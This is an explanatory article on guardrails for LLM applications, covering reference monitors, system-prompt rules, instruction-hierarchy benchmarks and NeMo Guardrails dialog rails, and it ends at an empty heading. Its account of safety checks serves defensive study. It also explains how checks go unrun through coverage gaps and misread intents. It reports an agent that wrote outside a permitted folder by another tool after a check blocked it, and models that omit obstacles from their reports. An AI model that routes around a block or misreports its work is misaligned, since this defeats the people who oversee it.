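# Guardrail systems for LLM applications: what triggers their checks and when the checks fail to run

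## What a guardrail is and what must happen before it can work

A guardrail is a check or rule that software applies to a large language model (LLM) while it is in use. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes the model's inputs or outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce some risk. It might stop a request before the model processes it, or change an answer before the user reads it. Companies use guardrails to keep customer-service chatbots on their subject, to keep private data out of answers, and to hold back actions an AI system is about to take on someone's computer.

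The open-source systems that Dong and colleagues compare differ considerably in design. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from NVIDIA, sits between the user and the model and runs rules written by the developer, called rails. Llama Guard, from Meta, is itself a language model that sorts messages into categories of harm. Guardrails AI tests a model's output against a specification and prompts the model again if the output fails. All three can check only the text that is passed to them.

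### The model and the program around it

An LLM application has two parts that its users rarely distinguish. The model takes in text and produces text, and ordinary code handles the rest, including the chat window, the login, the database connection and the loop that passes messages back and forth. In a bank's support assistant, for example, the bank's program puts the customer's question into a request, sends it to the model (which usually runs on the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic) and displays the reply.

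The request contains a list of messages, each with a role. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, for instance that the assistant should discuss only the bank's own products. User messages contain what the customer typed, and assistant messages contain the model's earlier replies. OpenAI's programming reference page *Create a conversation* describes instructions in the system or developer role as taking precedence over those in the user role. However, this precedence is a tendency the model learns in training, and the system prompt reaches the model as more text.

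The model retains nothing of the conversation between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes a stateless interface in which the application sends the whole history every time, so a customer's fifth question is sent with the first four and their answers. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement, along with a newer one in which OpenAI stores the conversation and the application sends only what is new. (Anthropic has a similar feature in beta.) Even when the history is stored, the model processes the earlier turns again, and OpenAI bills for them.

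Whoever assembles the conversation history controls its contents, and the program labels each message with a role. Anthropic lets developers insert assistant messages that its model, Claude, never wrote, and OpenAI only presumes that messages in the assistant role came from the model. A check on the newest user message covers only a small part of what the model reads.

Tools let an application do more than generate text. The developer gives the model a list of functions, such as one that looks up an account balance, and the model can respond with a tool call, a structured request to run one of them. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself. The application's code, or in some cases Anthropic's servers, performs the operation and returns the result. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence: the application sends the prompt and the list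 of tools, receives a tool call, runs the code, sends the result back to the model, and receives either a final answer or another call.

An agent repeats this sequence. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agents as AI models that act for a user by calling tools in a loop. Their example is a request to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. To carry out this one-sentence request, the agent searches the user's email, retrieves several messages and writes to storage, and each result enters the model's input as text the user didn't type.

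A model's output has no effect until a program acts on it. Every message to the model, and every action that follows from a reply, passes through code that could run a guardrail check, but the code runs one only if its developers built it to.

### Rails in the model and rails around it

*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of constraining a model. The first, embedded rails, comes from training. The company that makes the model collects ratings of its answers and trains it towards the better-rated ones. The model then tends to refuse requests such as one for help with a weapon. Nothing has to call an embedded rail, because it is part of how the model behaves, but an application developer can't easily change it.

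Developers write programmable rails themselves. The rails are human-readable and work with different models. A separate program applies them at run time, acting as a proxy between the user and the model. A bank that wants its assistant to stop recommending particular shares can write a rail instead of waiting for a model company to retrain the model.

Programmable and embedded rails overlap. Rebedea and colleagues say the most common way to create programmable rails is prompting, which means adding text to the user's input to specify how the model should behave. A rule in a system prompt is programmable because the developer can quickly rewrite it, but its effect depends on the model's training, as an embedded rail's does.

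They advise using both kinds together, and their own test suggests why. On a balanced set of harmful and helpful prompts, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo blocked 93% of the harmful ones unaided. Adding one rail to check the user's message and another to check the answer raised the figure to nearly 99%, but 2% of the helpful prompts were also blocked. The model is long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. A test like this sends the message through the first rail and the answer through the second by design, so it can measure how good a check is when it runs but not how often the check would run in somebody's application.

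### Invoked, correct and obeyed

A guardrail stops harmful text or a harmful action only if three things happen. First, an event, instruction or line of code (the trigger) has to run the check on that text or action. Second, the check has to detect the problem. Third, the program has to act on the result by dropping the message, replacing the answer or refusing the tool call.

A short sample rule in the NeMo Guardrails paper shows that running a check is separate from acting on its result. When a user message arrives, the rule runs an action named *check_jailbreak*, which looks for attempts to talk the model out of its restrictions, and stores a yes-or-no result for whether the message is allowed. If the result is no, two further lines remove the bot's last message and display a stock notice instead. If a developer deleted those two lines, the check would still run as accurately as before,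 but the user would receive the bot's answer whatever the result.

The three conditions multiply:

**share stopped = coverage × detection rate × share of verdicts enforced**

Coverage here is the share of harmful text and actions on which the check is invoked. The detection rate is the share of those items that the check flags, and the last factor is the share of flagged items that the program then blocks. Because the second and third shares are each calculated only from the items counted in the one before, the three can be multiplied without assuming they are independent.

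As an invented example, suppose coverage is 0.60, the detection rate is 0.95 and the share of verdicts enforced is 0.98. Out of 1,000 harmful items, 400 are never checked. The detector flags 570 of the remaining 600, and the program blocks about 559 of those. The application therefore stops about 56% of harmful items, the product of the three rates, even though the detector catches 95% of the items it checks.

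Of the roughly 441 items that get through, 400 were never checked, so a better detector would help little. A perfect detector would raise the overall share of items stopped from 0.56 to 0.59, while keeping the old detector and raising coverage to 0.90 would raise it to 0.84.

The formula can overstate how well a system is protected because it treats each factor as a fixed average, as if harmful items arrived without regard to where the checks are. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a monitor that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time leaves an attacker the remaining 1% to exploit. Gaps in coverage are worse, because an unchecked path lets everything through every time. An application might check 95% of its traffic and still miss most harmful items if they arrive in the other 5%. The formula also leaves out false alarms, although a check that flagged every message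 would be useless despite its perfect detection rate.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for the first of these conditions since the 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and asked a panel how to stop legitimate users from reaching data they weren't cleared for. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), based its answer on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user is allowed to do.

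Anderson set three requirements for such a mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, it "must always be invoked", and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two requirements. The second requirement means that if the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and testable.

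The report then applied the test to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to go through the operating system's supervisor to read or write files, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, so these ordinary operations bypassed a check that otherwise worked. The supervisor couldn't serve as the reference monitor either, because it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

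In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called the requirement of constant invocation "complete mediation", a term engineers still use: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant this to cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers are most likely to forget it. They also wanted designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since then.

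Another of their principles, which also applies to guardrails, was to prefer mechanisms that list what to permit over mechanisms that list what to refuse. A mistake in a list of what to permit blocks something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, while a mistake in a list of what to refuse lets something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Most content guardrails list what to refuse, so a user whose message skipped the check gets a normal-looking answer.

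The old standard doesn't fit a guardrail perfectly. Anderson's monitor looked up an entry in a table, whereas a guardrail that judges whether a message is harmful or off topic estimates something about its meaning, often with another language model. It could fully meet the requirement of constant invocation (coverage of 1) and still be wrong one time in twenty. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and that is probably the right way to use them here.

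### The same standard for LLM agents

Researchers returned to these ideas in 2025 and 2026, as agents began to act on files and accounts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and put a reference monitor between the model and everything worth protecting. The monitor may consist of several checks in different places, as long as together they cover every security-relevant action before it happens. The paper classifies eleven real attacks by the principles they violated. Three involved a failure of complete mediation and all eleven involved information flowing where it shouldn't, which suggests that checking every action is necessary but far from sufficient.

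In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) grade current defences for agents against Anderson's requirements. Rules in the system prompt meet none of them. Checks outside the model can be tamper-proof and impossible to bypass, but only on the path they cover. For example, the file tool in Google's Gemini CLI refuses to write outside the project folder even in its most permissive mode. In all five of the authors' runs with a real model, the coding agent wrote a file there anyway through a different tool, which the check didn't cover. In four of the five, it did so after the file tool's check had run and correctly blocked the write.

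Proposals differ on where the check should sit. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that the tool call is always the right place, because when an agent operates a browser by clicks and keystrokes, a rule has nothing meaningful to test. *Kairos* (2026) puts its monitor on the host computer, where data enters and leaves, on the ground that monitors at the tool level cover only the actions an agent declares. *AgentBouncer* (2026) places the check at system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) extends mediation to every step of the agent's reasoning loop. *AgentKernel* (2026) treats the location as secondary and accepts either a library inside the application or a separate gateway, as long as the agent has no other route to the same resources.

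This disagreement reflects a trade-off. A check low in the system is hard to avoid, but it receives a file name or a network address, with little indication of what the user wanted. That may be enough to protect a password file, but it doesn't help determine whether a chatbot has strayed into medical advice.

None of these designs easily meets all of Anderson's requirements, either. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) places its monitor on every tool call, but acknowledges that the monitor is only partly tamper-proof and that the part simple enough to verify is a text matcher that an adversary can evade. *Agenra* (2026) has a core with mathematical proofs of its functions, but it can't enforce a rule that is missing from the policy. *AgentBouncer* sends cases outside its preset profile to a language model and reuses the verdicts for the rest of the run, which is the kind of shortcut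 that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted.

"Always invoked" also doesn't specify what invokes the check, which in an LLM application could be any of four things. The first is the model itself, when the developer writes the rule into the system prompt. The rule then takes effect only if the model follows it. The second is software such as NeMo Guardrails, which identifies what the user's message means and runs the rules assigned to that meaning. The third is the application's code, which can call the check at fixed points, such as when each user message arrives. The fourth is the platform beneath the application, which can run the check on all the traffic that passes through it, even if the application's developer didn't request it.

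## Rules in the system prompt: leaving the check to the model

The simplest guardrail is a sentence in the system prompt. For example, a bank that doesn't want its assistant to give share tips can add "do not recommend particular shares". Many developers use no other guardrail.

A rule in the system prompt needs no second model or extra request, so the customer waits no longer for an answer. The model can also use the whole conversation when it applies the rule. Suppose a customer has been comparing two companies and then types "so which one?" A filter that receives only the newest message lacks the context to interpret this, but the model has the earlier turns and can recognise a request for a share tip. A rule in ordinary language also covers cases its author didn't foresee. If the customer asks for a fable in which an owl picks a share, a capable model will usually apply the rule.

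Recent models follow rules of this kind well. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on requests that went against the system prompt. On average, the models followed rules about permitted subjects and opinions in 93.8% of cases, and a rule confining the assistant to one subject in 97.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% across all the kinds of system rule in the benchmark. A developer may reasonably rely on a system prompt rule alone if the worst outcome is an off-topic answer about football.

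Each rule in the system prompt takes up context space, because the application sends it with every request. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their standing instructions to avoid bloated context. If developers add a rule after every incident, the prompt soon becomes long, and models follow long lists of rules less reliably.

### How a written rule takes effect

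When a rule is in the system prompt, invocation, detection and enforcement all have to happen while the model generates its reply. The model generates the reply one token at a time, and all the text in the request, including the rule, influences each token. No separate program or step compares the reply with the rule and returns a verdict.

Leaving the check to the model makes failures hard to diagnose. If a bank's assistant recommends a share despite a rule against it, the log contains the prompt, the question and the answer. The developer can't tell from these whether the rule had no influence, the model treated the question as an exception, or the customer's insistence outweighed the rule.

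Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that models learn through training to give the system prompt precedence, so they can make ordinary errors in doing so. DeepSeek's R1 is an extreme case. Its published template puts the system prompt at the front of the conversation with no marker, and the model did poorly on many of their tests.

OpenAI researchers had already tried to make the ranking explicit. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, observed that models often gave a developer's text the same priority as text from untrusted users and third parties, and they proposed training models on a fixed order. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the current version of that order precisely. The system role, which OpenAI reserves for its own instructions, ranks highest, followed by the application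 developer, the user and the results of tools. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions from role i, counting down from the top. Then:

**Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply satisfies both; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁**

In the bank's case, the developer's rule removes every reply that recommends a share. If the customer asks for an answer in French, many of the remaining replies satisfy both instructions, and the model should choose one of those. If the customer asks for a share tip, no remaining reply satisfies the request, so the model should disregard it. A program given the sets could apply this definition exactly, but a language model can only approximate it.

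### Telling the model to call a safety tool

A developer can combine a written rule with a real check by giving the model a tool, such as *check_advice*, and instructing it in the system prompt to call the tool before answering any question about investments. The tool might be a classifier trained on examples of financial advice.

This arrangement can save money because a slow or expensive check runs only on the questions that need it, and the model can use the whole conversation to judge which ones do. The check is also a separate program, so the developer can log its results.

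But the check runs only if the model calls it. If the model treats a question about investments as general chat, it makes no tool call, and the customer receives an ordinary answer. The model also writes the tool's input and may pass on a summary that leaves out the troubling part. The tool returns its verdict as text, which has no effect unless the model follows a further instruction to act on it.

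One group of tests by McCauley and colleagues resembles a safety check, though they didn't test safety tools. The user's task required a certain tool call, and text returned by a tool contained an instruction against making it. On average, models still made the call in 63.9% of cases. They would probably call a safety tool more reliably in ordinary use, where nothing in the conversation discourages the call, but the check matters most when such text is present. In the same benchmark, models followed a system rule forbidding all tool calls in only 53.2% of cases when the user's request conflicted with it. Models seem to control their tool calls less reliably than their choice of subject.

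The developer can remove the uncertainty by having the application hold back every answer until the tool has run. The application's code then triggers the check, and the instruction in the prompt is no longer needed.

### When the rule isn't in the request

A model can follow a written rule only if the rule is in the text it receives. Mistral, a French model company, offered a general safety prompt that developers could add by setting a parameter named *safe_prompt* to true. The prompt, quoted in Mistral's *Safe Prompt*, begins "Always assist with care, respect, and truth" and tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or prejudiced content. Mistral placed this text ahead of the developer's messages. In Mistral's own trial with the prompt, its models declined every request in a set that asked for prohibited content, but still answered a harmless question about how to kill a Linux process.

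Mistral adds the safety prompt only if the caller asks for it. Two third-party guides, Weaver's *Mistral* and the reference for Glitch9's client library, both give the default for *safe_prompt* as false. A developer who didn't know about the parameter would therefore send every request without the safety prompt and see nothing unusual in the replies. Mistral has since deprecated the parameter, and its *Moderation & Guardrailing* recommends Custom Guardrails instead, which let developers declare moderation rules in the request. Custom Guardrails run a moderation check rather than relying on a prompt, but the developer still has to ask for them.

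Cohere, a model company, has a comparable setting, *safety_mode*, that keeps some core protections on by default, so a developer who forgets to set it still has them. However, the setting reverts to this default whenever a request includes tools or documents, whatever value the developer specified. A developer who chose the strict mode and later added document search to the assistant would lose the stricter rules, even though the code still specifies strict mode.

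A rule can also get lost when an agent hands part of its task to a sub-agent, which starts from a new request. The sub-agent receives the bank's rule only if the program copies it into that request or the first agent includes it in the instructions it writes.

A model can also lose access to a rule during a long task, because it can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* describes a coding model trained to continue across several windows by compaction, which replaces the full history with a shorter version. The program can restore the system prompt at the start of each window, so a rule there is fairly safe. A restriction the user mentioned an hour into the task remains available only if the shortened history includes it. InfoQ (2026) reports that with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's coding agent Codex gained an experimental feature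 that keeps notes across windows and lets the model search earlier ones. The model can then recover a lost restriction if it searches for it.

### When another instruction wins

A rule that does reach the model competes with everything else in the request. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this with pairs of contradictory instructions. In one example, the system prompt required at least ten sentences, while the user wanted a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. The study combined 100 writing tasks with six such pairs and tested each instruction in a pair as the system prompt's rule, which made 1,200 combinations. A program graded the responses.

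When given only one of the two instructions, the six models followed it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When the instructions conflicted, the models followed the one in the system prompt in 9.6% to 45.8% of cases on average, depending on the model. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" helped most models, but the best result was only 63.8%, from GPT-4o on the simpler prompts.

The models also favoured certain kinds of instruction regardless of which message contained them, and their replies rarely mentioned that the instructions conflicted. With the plain system prompt, 12% of GPT-4o's replies and 2.7% of Claude's acknowledged the conflict, so the user and the developer usually wouldn't learn of it.

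Length and capitalisation are a harsh test in one respect, since users can reasonably expect to decide them. Even so, none of these requests was hostile. Customers can't read the system prompt, so they contradict it by accident while asking ordinary questions.

Newer models do much better. In the 2026 benchmark by McCauley and colleagues, which includes 499 conflicts between system prompt and user, the system rule held in 84.6% of cases on average. GPT-4o averaged 40.8% in the first study, and GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% in the second. The studies use different tasks, so the gap isn't an exact measure of progress, but it is probably too large for the tasks alone to explain.

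Scores varied widely around the average. Closed models averaged 88.7%, while open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, averaged 78.6%. One open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B, scored 60.4%. A company that moves its assistant to a cheaper model may make every rule in the prompt less reliable, even if the prompt stays the same.

The wording of a rule also affects adherence. On 99 tests that McCauley and colleagues ran in several versions, adherence rose from 78.3% for a plainly stated rule to 93.2% for one with strengthening clauses, including an instruction to ignore attempts to override it. The score fell to 85.0% when the prompt also dictated the exact refusal. To pass that version, a response had to use the scripted refusal as well as obey the rule, so adherence to the rule itself may not have dropped.

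Applications that read emails, files or webpages may also take in instructions that conflict with the user's task. When text from a tool contained such instructions, the models resisted them in 69.6% of cases on average. A model's score on conflicts with users only partly predicted its score on conflicts with tool text. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on the first and 61.2% on the second.

### When the rule loses influence

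A rule can also have less effect as other text accumulates around it, even if nothing contradicts it. The evidence for this is older and thinner than the evidence on conflicts.

Mu and colleagues took the prompt of a text adventure game and added between one and twenty rules, each requiring the model to output certain text under certain conditions. The test involved no conflicting instructions or long conversations. Models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number grew. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained to reason before answering, held up better than most. Real prompts collected from two public libraries contained 5.1 rules on average, so a typical assistant has far fewer than twenty, though a bank's compliance requirements could easily add up to that many.

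They also tested the effect of earlier turns by inserting 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, before the user's request. Examples spread over separate turns generally made the model stray from its instructions more than examples in one message did, and adding more turns made the problem worse. This result comes from one small model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers had trained further. The repeated examples may matter more than the length of the conversation, because after twenty translations the most natural continuation is another translation.

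*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving the system prompt's text extra weight while the model generates its reply. Mu and colleagues tried several versions of this remedy and saw little improvement.

It is unclear how quickly adherence declines in practice. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites two benchmarks in which models followed instructions less well as the context grew longer and the instructions more complex. It also mentions a curve in which compliance collapses between the fifth and twentieth turns, but the curve comes from an illustrative example in a blog post. The newer figures from McCauley and colleagues can't show how adherence changes over several user turns, because each test has only one.

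Some of the apparent decline in rule-following over long conversations may come from breaches adding up at a constant rate. If a model follows a rule 98% of the time at every turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of getting through 20 relevant turns without a breach is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so about one such conversation in three contains a breach. A developer reading transcripts would find more breaches in the long ones even though the twentieth turn was no riskier than the first. To detect a real decline, the developer has to compare the breach rate at late turns with the rate at early ones.

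### Training models to rank instructions

Training can improve adherence, and the latest results support this. Guo and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained GPT-5-Mini on deliberately easy tasks, such as including the word "kiwi" in a reply or keeping a PIN secret. Another model wrote a lower-ranking message that contradicted the rule, and a short program graded the answer. Because the tasks were easy, a failure usually meant that the model had ranked the instructions wrongly. Across 16 benchmarks, the model followed the higher-ranking rule in 94.1% of cases after training, up from 84.1%, cutting failures by about 63%.

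A model could also score well on such tasks by refusing everything. To prevent this, the researchers included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusals of them as failures. Without these requests in training, adherence was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the helpfulness score on safety-related conversations dropped from 77.3% to 61.3%. The final model's win rate in ordinary chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, still fell slightly, from 71% to 66%.

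Adherence rose from 83% to 95% in conflicts between developer and user, but stayed at 86% in conflicts between system and developer. The improvement would therefore help a bank writing rules for its customers, but not a platform writing rules for the developers who build on it.

With a written safety policy in the system prompt, training reduced the model's rate of unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. Several common additions, such as repeating the rule after the user's message, helped the trained model less than the original and reduced its general ability more. These results are probably the best evidence for relying on the prompt alone. However, when people were paid to make the trained model break the rules, it failed on 11.7% of tasks, and adding a separate check on its answers reduced that to 7.1%.

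Training of this kind makes a model more likely to follow a rule when a message contradicts it. It can't supply a rule that the application never sent, and the model achieved the 0.7% figure with the safety policy in its context.

### The instructions in Codex

Whether a model reports problems can depend heavily on the prompt that comes with a particular product. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions that OpenAI added in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

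An ordinary content filter would struggle to catch such a failure because the sentence "I have finished the report" contains nothing harmful or off topic. A checker would need the record of the failed file access to notice what was missing. The model already has that record, so a written instruction to report obstacles can work.

The instructions are part of Codex, though. A company that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 writes its own prompt, and it should expect more of the omissions OpenAI measured unless it includes similar instructions. Its developers could easily miss this if they judged the model by using Codex.

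*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched for unintended behaviours that models acquire from their training data, then repeated the search on Claude models with Anthropic's published system prompts in place. The prompts greatly reduced the failure rates but didn't eliminate the behaviours. A developer who replaces such a prompt therefore needs to test the model again with the new one.

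## Checks triggered by the recognised intent of a message: dialog rails in NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails lets a developer move a rule out of the system prompt and into a separate program. When a customer sends a message, a model summarises its meaning in a short phrase, such as "ask about politics", and the program looks for a rule that the developer has attached to that phrase. NVIDIA calls the phrase a canonical form and the rule a dialog rail.

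The design of dialog rails comes from an older kind of chatbot. Before LLMs, a company that wanted an assistant to book flights would usually build a classifier, which sorted each message into one of a fixed list of intents, and a dialogue manager, which chose the next step from a fixed set. These assistants stayed on topic, but they took a lot of work to build and handled requests their designers hadn't listed poorly. Rebedea and colleagues kept the dialogue manager and replaced the classifier with an LLM.

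An intent classifier has to pick from a fixed list, whereas the LLM in NeMo Guardrails can express a message's intent as any phrase, called a canonical form, using the developer's own forms only as examples. The assistant can therefore respond to messages the developer didn't plan for, but the LLM can also generate a canonical form that matches none of the developer's rules.

### The case for writing rules as conversations

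Developers write dialog rails in Colang, a language that mixes English with the layout of Python. A compliance officer who doesn't program could read a Colang rule, called a flow, and object to it. Once a message matches a flow, the assistant takes the next step written there, so the officer can predict what it will do. The officer couldn't predict this from a system prompt, though it is just as easy to read.

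A flow can also specify a whole exchange. NVIDIA's *Colang 1.0 Language Syntax* includes one flow that authenticates the user before continuing, and another that asks how the user is feeling and branches on the answer. A bank could use the same constructs to make its assistant confirm a customer's identity, ask for the amount and call the payment function, in that order. The program tracks the position in the flow, so the order doesn't depend on how well the model follows instructions.

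Flows can also send questions on some subjects to other software. In one of Rebedea and colleagues' examples, questions about mathematics and distances go to WolframAlpha, and the model uses the result to write its answer. The flows are independent of the model, so a bank that changes its model supplier can keep its flow files.

NVIDIA's *Topical Rails* guide compares a flow with an instruction, using a demonstration assistant for a company's staff. With only general instructions, the assistant refused a cooking question but began to help when the user reworded it. With an added flow that declines questions about cooking, it refused the reworded request too. This is one exchange with a tutorial bot, so it does not show how often a flow would succeed where an instruction fails.

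### From message to reply

The NeMo Guardrails runtime is event-driven. NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* describes three stages, each of which starts when the previous one produces an event.

The user's message creates an event named *UtteranceUserActionFinished*, which triggers a built-in flow that works out the message's canonical form. The software has already converted each example message in the developer's files into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The flow first searches these vectors for the five examples closest to the new message. It puts these examples and their canonical forms into a prompt, along with general instructions, a sample conversation and the current conversation. The model completes the prompt by writing a canonical form for the new message. The runtime keeps only the first line of the model's output and creates a *UserIntent*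 event from it.

Because the five results are individual examples, they may all belong to one form. If a rule has few examples, or its examples are worded unlike what customers type, its form may not appear among the results. The model could still write the right phrase, but it would have less information to work from.

The runtime then needs a next step, which any flow written for this canonical form can supply. The same event also triggers a built-in flow that asks the model to choose a step, and the runtime chooses between the flows by priority. Developers' flows have a priority of 1 by default and the built-in flow has 0.9, so the model chooses only if no written flow supplies a next step. In that case, a second vector search finds the five most relevant flows, and the model predicts a step using them as examples. Rebedea and colleagues intended this to help the system generalise. If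 a travel company has written a flow for booking bus tickets and a customer asks for a flight, the model should predict a similar step.

The next step may be an action, such as looking up a balance, or a reply from the assistant. If the developer has supplied the wording, the runtime uses it unchanged. Otherwise the model writes the reply, guided by the canonical form chosen for it and by similar examples. The runtime then looks for another step and stops when there are none left.

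A message can therefore need one to three model calls. NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* shows both extremes with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. The greeting "Hello!" matched a flow with ready-made replies and took one call and 0.48 seconds. "What is the capital of France?" matched no flow, so the model had to write the form, choose the next step and compose the answer, which took three calls and 1.79 seconds.

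### A flow that declines political questions

Suppose the bank wants its assistant to stay out of politics. In Colang 1.0, the developer could write:

```
define user ask about politics
  "Which party should I vote for?"
  "What do you think of the president?"
  "Is the government doing a good job?"
```

define bot decline politics
  "I can't discuss politics, but I can help with your account."

define flow politics
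  user ask about politics
  bot decline politics
```

A customer types "Who would you vote for on Thursday?" The search finds the three political examples and two others from elsewhere in the bank's files. The model writes `ask about politics`. The politics flow matches, and its priority of 1 puts it ahead of the built-in flow. The next step is `bot decline politics`, so the runtime sends the customer the reply the developer supplied for that step, without calling a model to write it.

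Another customer types "Would my mortgage be safer if the opposition won?" The model might write `ask about mortgages`. Calling the message political could be just as reasonable, but the runtime keeps only one form. The politics flow doesn't start because it needs a *UserIntent* event with different words. If the bank has no flow for mortgages, the model chooses the next step, perhaps `respond about mortgages`, and then writes an answer comparing the parties' housing policies.

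The program worked normally, handling the message as it had handled the question about France. The rule against politics never ran, even though it is correct and still in the file.

A flow can also fail to run when the model interprets a message correctly but words the intent differently from the flow. For example, if the model writes `ask about elections`, a flow that requires `ask about politics` doesn't match.

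After a missed match, the second search may well find the politics flow among the five most relevant flows, and the model may copy its refusal instead of giving a political answer. The customer then sees much the same thing as if the rule had run. But this refusal depends on what the model generates, as it would with a rule in the system prompt, so the response could be different next time.

A flow takes effect only when a message's canonical form matches it. The dialogue manager then takes the next step from the file, so Rebedea and colleagues' description of flows as rules "that the LLM should always follow" is fair for those messages. Even after a match, the model has some freedom in what it says if the developer hasn't supplied the words. In NVIDIA's cooking demonstration, the flow specified only that the assistant should refuse, and the model added a comment about what the company allowed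 staff to do in the kitchen.

The failure on the mortgage question could also be counted as one of detection rather than coverage, since the software did classify the message, but wrongly. The distinction makes little practical difference for a flow that only declines a subject, but it matters more when the flow calls another check. In one of Rebedea and colleagues' examples, the assistant answers questions about an employment report, and a flow for `ask about report` runs a fact-checker on the answer. If the model assigns a question some other form, the fact-checker doesn't run, however accurate it is. Their example of a check for invented facts likewise runs only on questions about people. If recognition succeeds on 80% of the relevant questions, neither check can have coverage above 0.8.

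Such failures are easier to find with dialog rails than with a rule in a prompt. The toolkit can print the conversation history with the canonical form beside each message. A developer who finds `ask about mortgages` next to a question about the opposition knows why the rule didn't run, and can add the question to the examples for politics.

### How often the model finds the right form

In 2023, Rebedea and colleagues measured intent recognition on Banking, a public collection of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 intents. They turned each intent into a canonical form with a simple flow, set aside three questions per intent (231 in total) for testing, and used others as examples for the vector search. They counted how often the model produced the right canonical form and how often the assistant reached the right next step.

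NVIDIA later added models to the results in *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance*, most recently in March 2024. The table shows selected results, given as the share of test questions handled correctly. Under exact matching, the model's phrase had to be the same as the listed form. Under similarity matching, a phrase that wasn't on the list counted as the closest listed form if the two were similar enough.

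| Model and examples per form | Form, exact | Form, similarity | Next step, exact | Next step, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, all | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| text-davinci-003, three | 0.65 | – | 0.73 | – |
| text-davinci-003, one | 0.50 | – | 0.63 | – |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, all | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| gemini-1.0-pro (added 2024) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| text-bison (added 2024) | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

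With only 231 questions, each figure could be off by about five points either way, so small differences mean little, but the large ones are informative. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 found the right form for half the questions when each form had one example, and for 77% with all of them. Rebedea and colleagues concluded that a form needs at least three examples. Three looks like a minimum, since the score rose another 12 points with more examples.

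NVIDIA's tutorial on topical rails gives only one example for most of its forbidden subjects, including violence and self-harm. NVIDIA says this is for simplicity and warns that performance depends strongly on the number and quality of examples. A developer who copied the file into a real product would start with the weakest setting in the test.

The model gpt-3.5-turbo wrote exactly the right form for only 38% of questions, but similarity matching raised its accuracy to 73%. In about a third of cases, then, the model had apparently understood the question but worded the form differently. Rebedea and colleagues recommend similarity matching for models that vary their wording in this way.

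The same files scored 77% with one OpenAI model and 38% with another, so the claim that dialog rails are independent of the model is only partly true. A bank that changes models can keep its flows, but it needs to test them again.

Rebedea and colleagues report that each of the three stages improves performance. On Banking, text-davinci-003 chose the right next step more often than it wrote the right form (83% against 77%), presumably because it sometimes got the step right despite a wrong form when it chose the step itself. But with similarity matching, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 73% on both. The last stage was not measured on Banking because the files had no prepared replies. On a second dataset, of small talk, text-davinci-003 improved only from 89% to 90% to 91% over the three stages.

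The models in the table are all old, and current ones would probably do better. The test was also easier than real use in two ways. The example questions came from the same collection as the test questions, whereas a developer usually has to guess what customers will type. And every test question belonged to one of the 77 forms, so the results don't show what happens to questions that fit none of them, or how often a flow would wrongly refuse a harmless question.

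### Fewer calls

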